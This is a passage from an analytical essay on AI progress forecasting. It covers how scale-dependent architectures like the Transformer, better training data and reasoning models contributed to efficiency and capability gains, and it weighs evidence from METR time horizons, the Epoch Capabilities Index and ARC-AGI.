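If the Transformer supplied most of the gain, we might expect a huge jump in 2017 and little afterwards. But a scale-dependent improvement keeps adding to measured efficiency for as long as compute grows. This follows from the scaling laws of the two methods. Suppose the old method needs compute C₁ to reach the same error that the new method reaches with C₂:

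A₁ × C₁^(−α₁) = A₂ × C₂^(−α₂)

Solving for C₁ gives:

C₁ = K × C₂^(α₂/α₁)

K is a constant that depends on A₁, A₂ and α₁. The compute-equivalent gain is C₁ divided by C₂:

gain = K × C₂^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows as a power of compute. For the modern Transformer and the LSTM, that power is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so ten times more compute makes the gain 2.4 times larger. (The power of 0.28 given earlier for the same pair describes growth with the LSTM's compute, C₁, which has to rise faster than the Transformer's to keep up.)

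Now suppose that developers increase training compute 4.1-fold every year. The gain then grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.73, each year:

| Years since the discovery | Growth in training compute | Growth in the measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 17-fold | 3-fold |
| 4 | 283-fold | 9-fold |
| 6 | 4,750-fold | 27-fold |
| 8 | 80,000-fold | 80-fold |

On a log scale this is a straight line, even though nobody has discovered anything since year zero. Under the model of random gains, several years of steady growth seemed to be strong evidence against progress by rare, large discoveries. That conclusion holds only if each discovery adds its whole gain as soon as it is made. When gains grow with compute, a single discovery can produce a smoother curve than twenty small discoveries a year.

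The same reasoning weakens an argument by Ho's team. They considered whether the Transformer was a pivotal innovation followed by less important ones, and found this less convincing because efficiency growth did not clearly slow after its release. But growing compute would have kept raising the Transformer's measured gain, so efficiency could have grown steadily after 2017 even if later innovations were less important.

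A scale-dependent discovery can still cause a jump in efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay, reports that the fitted curves imply about a 91-fold gain over the LSTM at the compute used for the first Transformer. If efficiency had been growing 2.7-fold a year, that gain would equal about four and a half years of progress. This is more than twice as many years as the 7.2-fold estimate implies, but less than half of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

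The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues can't distinguish methods that add the same amount of capability at every level of compute from methods that increase the capability gained with each tenfold rise in compute. It assumes all progress is of the first kind. Methods of the second kind help more at larger compute budgets. The distinction doesn't matter for some purposes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the frontier, treats a larger exponent as equivalent to multiplying one of its growth rates by a constant, so its conclusions stay the same.

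### Efficiency growth depends on the starting point

Gundlach's team also argue that the measured growth in efficiency depends on the baseline. For a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year. (The fitted exponents give 73% for the modern Transformer and 59% for the early one.) They estimate that the advantage over ordinary Transformers without the experts is always twofold, so it doesn't grow.

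Both measurements are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much compute developers have saved by not using a method from the 1990s. That saving grows because developers use more compute, so its growth doesn't help a developer who already uses Transformers.

A forecaster who mixes the two can get the wrong date. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute than today's models have, measured by today's methods, and methods stop improving. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, AGI would take 4.9 years. A forecaster who measures efficiency against LSTMs would calculate that effective compute grows 7.1-fold a year (4.1 × 1.73) and predict AGI in 3.5 years.

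The mistake is to measure the yearly growth in LSTM compute but the total increase in Transformer compute. The LSTM needs disproportionately more compute at larger scales, so a thousandfold increase for a Transformer is equivalent to an increase of 1,000^1.39, or about 14,600-fold, for an LSTM. At 7.1-fold a year, that also takes 4.9 years.

### How far can the experiments be trusted?

The largest Transformers in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves by almost five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents change it greatly. Gundlach's team tested this by making the gap between the exponents 25% wider or narrower while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the gap without fixing any point on the curve, the gain ranged from 17-fold to more than two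 million-fold. The Transformer and the rebalancing accounted for most of the gain in every case.

The apparent gap between the experiments and the statistics also depends on the scale chosen to represent the frontier. GPT-4's estimated training compute was over a thousand times the amount the reconstruction uses for 2023. Extending the early Transformer's curve to that level would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 40,000, which is more than the 22,000 to be explained. The gap is therefore much less certain than a single factor of 6.5 suggests.

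The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach's team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, LSTMs might scale better than the experiments show. Something similar happened with SGD, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for training Transformers. Recent work found that most of the difference disappears with the right settings.

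Other features of the experiments favoured the LSTM. The models read only 128 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and Ho's team note that Transformers may have a larger advantage on long passages. Counting arithmetic operations also doesn't account for how inefficiently LSTMs run on parallel chips. Some of these biases should cancel out, but nobody knows how many.

The experiments also held the training data fixed and stopped before post-training, so they did not measure the effect of discoveries such as reasoning models. The shares in the table cover only gains in how efficiently models learn to predict text, which is only part of what makes models useful.

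Crediting one discovery with its whole gain at large scale also leaves out the advances that made that scale possible. Several of the changes that hardly reduced compute made training more stable, and engineers had to invent ways to split one training run across thousands of chips. These contributions have a compute-equivalent gain close to 1, but without them developers could not have trained Transformers at the scale where the 352-fold gain appears. Many more advances were necessary than had a large measured gain.

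### A separate study of the same question

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion mainly from published results. They call an innovation compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. They estimated the gains as follows:

| Innovation | Type | Gain |
|---|---|---|
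| Transformer | Compute-dependent | 20 to 50 |
| Mixture of experts | Compute-dependent | 7 to 11 |
| Sparse attention (each word is compared with only some of the others) | Compute-dependent | 4.8 to 7 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model answers) | Compute-dependent | 1 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.7 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.67 |
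| FlashAttention (speeds up the same calculation) | Compute-independent | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster |

When these gains are multiplied together and compared on a logarithmic scale, the compute-dependent innovations account for 86–89% of the total, almost the same as Gundlach's 88%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because most of the estimates come from the papers that introduced each method, which tend to report larger gains than later tests do. The upper figure for the Transformer also comes from comparing it with an ensemble, and improving a translation score by having a group of models work together takes a lot of compute. The gains may also overlap, as they did in Gundlach's ablations.

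The team tested several of the innovations on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Change | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

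A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient. The two compute-dependent methods were harmful in the smaller model and nearly neutral in the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But neither method was reported to save compute at the scales tested. The two figures for the larger model are also doubtful, because both methods finished with a lower error than the baseline, which should have given them gains of at least 1 by the team's definition.

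The results for the compute-independent methods fit that label less well. The methods' combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, they would help little in a large model. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped every run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training.

These results also differ from Gundlach's on whether gains multiply. In the smaller model, multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. In the larger model, the figures were 1.92 and 1.80. Sanderson's team added improvements to an older model, while Gundlach's team removed them from a modern one, which may explain part of the difference. If so, the car analogy applies to parts removed from a system that engineers designed around them, and less to parts added one at a time.

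### The example of DeepSeek-V3

Sanderson's team used DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, to show how much computing power better methods can save. Training it took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as long, 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100, and performed about as well or worse.

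This compares two companies' entire training methods. DeepSeek-V3 combined a mixture of experts with a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, and the two models learned from different data. Chip hours also don't directly measure operations. Sanderson's team acknowledge these problems, but still use 11 as the upper end of their estimate for the mixture-of-experts design alone. Their lower estimate of 7 is more reliable because it compares models that used the same number of operations per word.

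Gundlach's team assume a twofold gain, but Forethought points to two later papers with much higher estimates. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20, and both find that the gain grows with compute. Replacing 2 with 7 in the reconstruction would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800, and three scale-dependent changes would then account for 97% of it. This would strengthen the case that a few advances dominate.

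Efficiency advances can be hard to count. Researchers proposed the basic mixture-of-experts idea in 1991, applied it to large language networks in 2017, and needed further inventions to spread work evenly among the experts and run them across many chips. A forecaster could count this as one breakthrough or as half a dozen smaller steps.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AI companies frequently find gains of about 1.2-fold, occasionally 2-fold and, every once in a while, about 10-fold. It takes almost thirteen 1.2-fold gains to equal one tenfold gain, so the small gains would contribute more than the largest ones if companies found at least thirteen of them for every tenfold gain. Amodei doesn't give exact frequencies, so his description is compatible with progress coming mostly from a few discoveries or from many small ones.

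### If compute stopped growing

The difference between the two accounts matters most when compute stops growing. An earlier version of Gundlach's reconstruction put the efficiency gain by 2025 at 21,400-fold. Forethought reports that the same methods would have produced only a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that gain would still have come from the Transformer.

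A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore expect measured efficiency growth to slow too, even if researchers keep making discoveries at the same rate. A forecast that lowers compute growth but leaves the efficiency trend unchanged would predict AI capabilities too early.

Forethought adds that compute affects which discoveries researchers notice. At a small scale, a new design has to beat an old one that experts have tuned for years, and an improvement that depends on scale may look useless. At a large scale, even a poor implementation of the Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. Breakthroughs may therefore arrive faster while compute is growing, and if so, forecasters can't estimate their rate without also forecasting compute. The past rate at fixed compute could mislead them in either direction, since researchers may find improvements with training runs of 10^27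 FLOP that nobody could have detected at 10^18.

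## How much of the gain came from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments couldn't show how much developers gain by choosing better text. Forecasters who count breakthroughs find few in training data, because it mostly improves through steady work. Engineers collect more of the web, remove duplicates and junk, and test which mixture produces the best model. Forecasters who extrapolate trends do capture these gains, but usually count them as algorithmic efficiency. Anson Ho of Epoch AI therefore considers "algorithmic progress" a slightly misleading name.

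### The case for data

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". He thought a large part of the remainder came from better data.

In one example, Millidge compared Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. The two have nearly identical designs, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributed almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which included a great deal of synthetic (machine-written) maths, code and exam-style questions. He was writing from experience and had no measurements. Qwen3 was also trained on more text than Llama 2, and that took more compute, so part of the difference isn't due to better data.

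Ho considers Millidge's case the best argument for this view, and he also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. He doubts that the design differences between the two models can explain such a large gain. He also notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent improvements can.

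His statistical evidence is weaker. When he and his colleagues split past efficiency gains into better use of data and better use of parameters, they attributed most of the gain to data. But the estimates were very uncertain, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

### How better data saves compute

A model trained on cleaner text wastes less of its training on noise. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of data quality to the Chinchilla scaling law and tested it by corrupting training data to different degrees. Prediction error rose predictably as quality fell, and models with cleaner data needed fewer parameters and less compute. The effective amount of data shrank more slowly than its quality, so halving the quality reduced the effective amount by less than half. But random corruption is easier to measure than the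 difference between good and bad web pages, so these results don't show how much real filtering saves.

Developers can also get more from the facts in text they already have by having another model rephrase it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model could be trained on a fact 100 times in the same words and still be unable to answer questions about it. When the training text stated the fact in varied ways, the model could use it.

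Distillation appears to save the most compute, but only if the teacher's training is left out. DistilBERT needed only 3% of its teacher's training compute, an apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher and 3 × 10^23 to train a student has used 3% more compute in total than if it had trained only the teacher. Synthetic data raises the same problem when a larger model generates it. Distillation lets a company copy a model it already has with little additional compute, but Ho points out that it doesn't by itself let the company reach higher capabilities with its largest training budget.

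### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new recipes on both old and new data, with the same compute. In September 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment of this kind by its host Dwarkesh Patel and college student Jerry Han.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. A recipe includes the model's design, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the other training settings. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

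Patel and Han measured the gains as follows:

1. They trained models with five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between size and data.
2. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't fairly compare prediction errors because the models had learned from different text.
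3. They calculated compute-equivalent gains from the smallest amount of compute with which a newer recipe or collection matched the score of the older one.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Text | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Both together | About 15-fold | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

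Adding the separate gains on a log scale gives data about two-thirds of the total:

ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) = 2.48 / 3.79 ≈ 66%

Patel and Han also checked whether a new recipe works only with particular data. They trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, once each, and fitted a simple formula:

score = average + effect of recipe + effect of data

The formula explained 88% of the variance in scores. Test noise and interactions between recipe and data account for the other 12%. Improvements to the recipe and to the data therefore seem mostly independent.

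The gains do overlap when measured in compute, however. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44, but changing both the recipe and the data produced only about a 15-fold gain (1.57 per year, compounded over six years). This can be true even if the additive formula is right, because the formula describes scores at one level of compute. Converting scores into compute depends on how steeply scores rise with compute, which can differ between combinations of recipe and data.

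In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes also guesses that better data contributed more than better learning algorithms to nanochat's cost advantage over GPT-2. The comparison is similar, since GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit and nanochat on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages.

### Why this doesn't contradict the Transformer's large share

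Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which changed how developers balance model size and data. Patel and Han's experiment excludes both. Their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, and they used the best balance of model size and data for every recipe, including those from before the correction. Their 3.7-fold gain therefore comes only from other changes since 2019.

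The two studies also measured different kinds of performance. Gundlach's team measured how well models predict a fixed type of text, while Patel and Han measured test scores. Data that improves a model's test scores may do little to improve its predictions of ordinary web pages.

Patel and Han found that The Pile, a collection that combines 22 sources, did surprisingly much worse than the older OpenWebText. They suspect that The Pile's patents, legal opinions and computer code were little help with general multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test might have ranked the two collections differently. The 12-fold gain therefore applies only to OLMES, and the gain on the abilities AGI needs could be larger or smaller.

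### Why the annual rate is so low

The 2.7-fold annual rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* would give a gain of almost 390-fold over the same six years, instead of 15-fold. Part of the difference is that the 15-fold estimate leaves out the Transformer, while that paper covered models from before and after the Transformer's invention.

Patel and Han give several other reasons. Their models were tiny, and some methods help most in large models or on long passages. They used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces) throughout, and their measure excludes improvements that only make a finished model cheaper to run. The recipes and collections they chose may not have been the best of each year. They also didn't test synthetic data, expert-written data or other new sources, so the 12-fold figure could understate data's total contribution.

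The gain from recipes is less certain than the ranges in the table suggest. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, and for most recipes they estimated the best value from tests of only five combinations of model size and data. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2 at smaller budgets but worse at the largest, and Patel and Han suspect noise in the tests.

They also warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

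Filtering may also matter less at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training text carefully, but a large one can also learn from lower-quality text. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that it has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. This is a serious problem for leading developers, who train some models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends for models of that size.

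Results from larger models suggest that the choice of text still matters well above Patel and Han's scale. *Physics of Language Models* cites Nvidia training runs of 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, each using nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in their experiment. The average score on ten tests was 53.2 with the FineWeb-Edu text collection, 57.0 with DCLM and 60.1 with Nvidia's own collection. That 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the new design feature the paper was testing. But all three collections are modern, and the scores don't show how much compute the better text saved.

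### Does progress depend on paying experts?

Most of the improvement from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb came from collecting and selecting text that people had already written. AI companies also buy new data, such as worked solutions from lawyers and programmers, and practice environments that score a model's attempts at a task.

Patel argued in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that data of both kinds drives most progress. He pointed out that developers of open models were only about four months behind the leaders. Rivals can learn from a leading model's answers but can't see the training tricks behind them, so he thought it would be hard to explain how they caught up so fast if the tricks mattered most. This is suggestive evidence at best, since rivals can also learn the tricks from published papers or rediscover them.

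Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed about paid data in an August 2026 conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, titled *Ryan Greenblatt*. He estimated that leading companies spend 10 or 20 times more on compute than on data. He thought progress would have been much the same without the last two doublings of expert-made data, and that practice environments had improved mainly because researchers had learned which ones to build and had AI systems do much of the building. He has also estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on expert-made examples stayed at about $100 million a year.

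Patel replied that oil accounts for only 1.5% of economic output, yet the economy would stop without it. He doubted that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 much better at programming without human experts. Both could be right, because Patel was asking what would happen with no expert data, while Greenblatt was asking what would happen with less of it. Greenblatt's question matters more to a forecaster who wants to know whether progress will slow when spending on experts stops growing.

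Public figures roughly fit his estimate of the spending. Mercor, one of several large suppliers of expert data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, of which about 91%, or $560 million, came from all of its AI developer customers combined (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). In the same six months, Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A proper ratio of data to compute spending would use one company's payments to all of its data suppliers, and would separate the compute used for research and training from the compute that serves customers.

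Greenblatt also said that replacing OpenWebText with a collection such as FineWeb is better described as an algorithmic improvement, because researchers find better filters by running experiments. On this view, most of the 12-fold gain came from many modest improvements in method, found through research into data, and a forecaster who counts breakthroughs would miss nearly all of them.

### When the material runs out

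A trend that depends on better data can continue without new ideas as long as developers have more text to collect or better ways to select it. But most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, so better filters will add little once developers have found its best pages.

Larger models can make up for only part of a shortage of data. The scaling law has one error term for model size, A / N^α, and another for data, B / D^β. When model size and data are best balanced, the two terms are similar. Even an infinitely large model removes only the first term, so the second can roughly double before the error returns to its old level. Chinchilla's value for β is about 0.28, so the developer could reduce the text by a factor of about 2^(1/0.28), or 12. Patel gives a similar figure of about 10.

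Data's effect on a forecast depends on what happens to compute. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency grows threefold, and data supplies two-thirds of the efficiency growth on a log scale, as in the small experiment. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and takes 2.8 years to increase a thousandfold. If data stopped improving, efficiency would grow only 1.44-fold a year (3^(1/3)), and the same increase would take 3.9 years. If training compute also stopped growing, it would take about 19 years. Data improvement and compute growth could slow down together, because developers normally need more text to make good use of more compute.

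Companies can create new training data, but this may become harder as models improve. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can easily obtain from human experts and their work. Filtering brings the average quality closer to this ceiling, and paid experts can demonstrate skills that web text rarely shows. For example, the web contains many finished financial spreadsheets but few step-by-step records of someone building one. Above the ceiling, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any human has made. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, partly because reinforcement learning already produces some data of this quality. Patel and Han found no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fail, but they didn't test it.

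A discovery that let models learn from much less data would also ease the shortage. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He sees little clear progress in closing this gap. If AGI has to learn new jobs from as few examples as people do, better data could keep raising test scores without giving models that ability.

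According to Forethought, a shortage of high-quality web text held back progress in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning compensated for it and maintained the overall pace.

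## Did reasoning models break the trend or continue it?

Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which are the best recent test of the two forecasting methods. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Researchers were already tracking several trends in AI capability by then, so we can compare progress before and after a known discovery.

### How reasoning models differ

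A language model can write out its working on a problem after pretraining alone, but it often does this badly. Developers improve it with a training loop:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths question with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests.
2. Have it write several attempts, each with its own chain of reasoning.
3. Reward the attempts that reach a correct answer.
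4. Adjust the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to reason as it did in those attempts.
5. Repeat with many more problems.

The loop reinforces any habit that leads to correct answers, such as checking a calculation or giving up on a bad approach. These habits take up a lot of text, so the finished model writes much more before it answers. Its scores therefore improve partly because it reasons better and partly because it reasons for longer.

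### A tenfold gain, at a price

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement as reasoning training. They plotted the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. They then paired each reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1's score, then divided that by GPT-4o's compute to get the compute-equivalent gain.

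On a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about ninefold. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the model's training compute.

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 11 months of progress. That is a lot for one discovery, but if its effect was a single jump, a forecaster who extrapolated the trend without anticipating the discovery would be wrong by less than a year.

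Reasoning models save compute in training but use more for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switching on its "extended thinking" multiplied this by another 10 to 20, for a total of roughly 20 to 60 times as much. A developer who instead follows the Chinchilla rule and uses ten times more pretraining compute gets a model about 3.2 times larger (√10), which needs about 3.2 times as much compute to produce each word.

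Ho and Berg attributed about half of Claude's gain to training and half to longer thinking, apparently on a log scale. If so, a tenfold gain would shrink to about threefold with extended thinking off.

These estimates are rough because the researchers had few data points and had to guess which models belonged together. They also understate the gain from reasoning. Later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, and the GPT curve reflects both, so it makes compute alone look more effective than it is. The curve therefore underestimates how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1.

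### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time people on a set of mostly software tasks, run the models on the same tasks, and fit a curve of this form:

chance of success = σ(s × (ln H − ln t))

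Here t is the time a human takes on the task, H is the model's horizon, and s sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%.

Most of the values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's November update.

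| Model | Date | Reasoning model? | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Yes | About 12 hours |
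| GPT-6 Astra | Reported in November 2026 | Yes | About a work week |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days. It doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. These periods overlap, so they don't give separate rates for before and after reasoning models, but they show that growth sped up. By November 2026, the doubling time was about 110 days.

The table also seems to show a jump, from 5 minutes to an hour in nine months. Much of it may come from how METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In its estimates, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. About 70% of the jump, on a log scale, falls between 5 and 30 minutes, so a modest improvement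 in the models could have produced that much of it.

This can't explain the fast growth since then, because task difficulty rises almost steadily with length for tasks longer than 30 minutes. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 115 days. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 59 to 212 days. METR has few tasks long enough to test such a model, and people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest.

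The measured rate also depends on which tasks METR uses. With its earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. Errors in the human times matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for them changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

Ryan Greenblatt thought scaling up reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only two to four hours, depending on the task set. He concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had sped up somewhat, without any very large jumps. METR's record therefore shows a steeper slope but no clear jump.

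### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one score, using the formula from Ho and colleagues that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025, and the reasoning models by 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

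The first reasoning model did not clearly break the trend. o1-mini scored 136.6, within the 90% prediction interval around the ordinary line, which reached up to 137.7 on that date. The full version of o1, released three months later, scored 142.7, above the interval's upper limit of 139.2 at that point. Its score was 8.4 points above the line, or about 16 months ahead.

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. The ordinary line would have reached about 144 by then, so the record was almost three years ahead of it. No model released by mid-August had beaten that score, though it was still within the reasoning line's prediction interval. Later scores may not be comparable because the index moved to a new statistical model in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

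Two statistical tests suggest that the change in slope is real. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compared a single straight line with two lines joined at a breakpoint, using data from 17 record-setting models. In the two-line fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, favoured this fit by 13.5 to 1.

That test put the breakpoint in April 2024, and its entire 90% interval ended before OpenAI released o1-mini. The early date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause of the acceleration, because the test fitted two lines that had to meet and so couldn't represent a jump. If progress jumps and then continues at a steeper slope, the best-fitting joined lines will tend to bend before the jump. The lines fitted separately to reasoning and ordinary models cross in February 2024, seven months before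 the first reasoning model, so we should expect an early breakpoint.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a test that allowed for jumps. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. It did this for the ECI, METR's horizon, a set of maths tests and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on all but WeirdML. On the other three, there was a jump at the switch to reasoning models, and the slope was two to three times steeper afterwards.

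However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and the two-line model had an unfair advantage because the researchers chose the split after seeing that reasoning models mattered. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no tools, unlike the tasks companies have focused on in training, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

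### How an index can hide a jump

Reasoning models improved some abilities much more than others. An early one did better than 62% of human competitors on Codeforces programming problems, compared with 11% for GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models greatly exceeded the earlier trend on a competition-style maths test but barely exceeded it on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can guess a photograph's location.

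Suppose an index averages ten tests, each rising 5 points a year. A discovery then adds 30 points on three tests and nothing on the others. That is six years of progress on those three tests, but the index rises only 9 points, less than two years of progress. The ECI also gives each model a single number, though not by simple averaging, so a model that improves sharply in maths and not at all elsewhere gets a score somewhere in between.

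ARC-AGI shows how large a jump can look on one benchmark. François Chollet designed it in 2019 to test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that an early version of o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times more compute. At the earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, the rise to 75.7% would have taken over 50 years.

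That figure depends on comparing o3 only with general language models. During 2024, programs built specifically for the ARC Prize contest raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%, on a different set of hidden puzzles. At that rate, they would have gained another 20 points in less than a year. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles. The jump was therefore equal to either half a century of progress or less than a year of it, depending on the baseline, and there are too few data points for a useful statistical test.

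A single benchmark can also show a jump when ability is rising steadily. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, four models with evenly spaced abilities of −4, −2, 0 and 2 score 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better but not by how much. If so, stretching one part of the scale could turn a jump into a straight line, and the scores alone could not show which version is right.

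### Two readings of the same record

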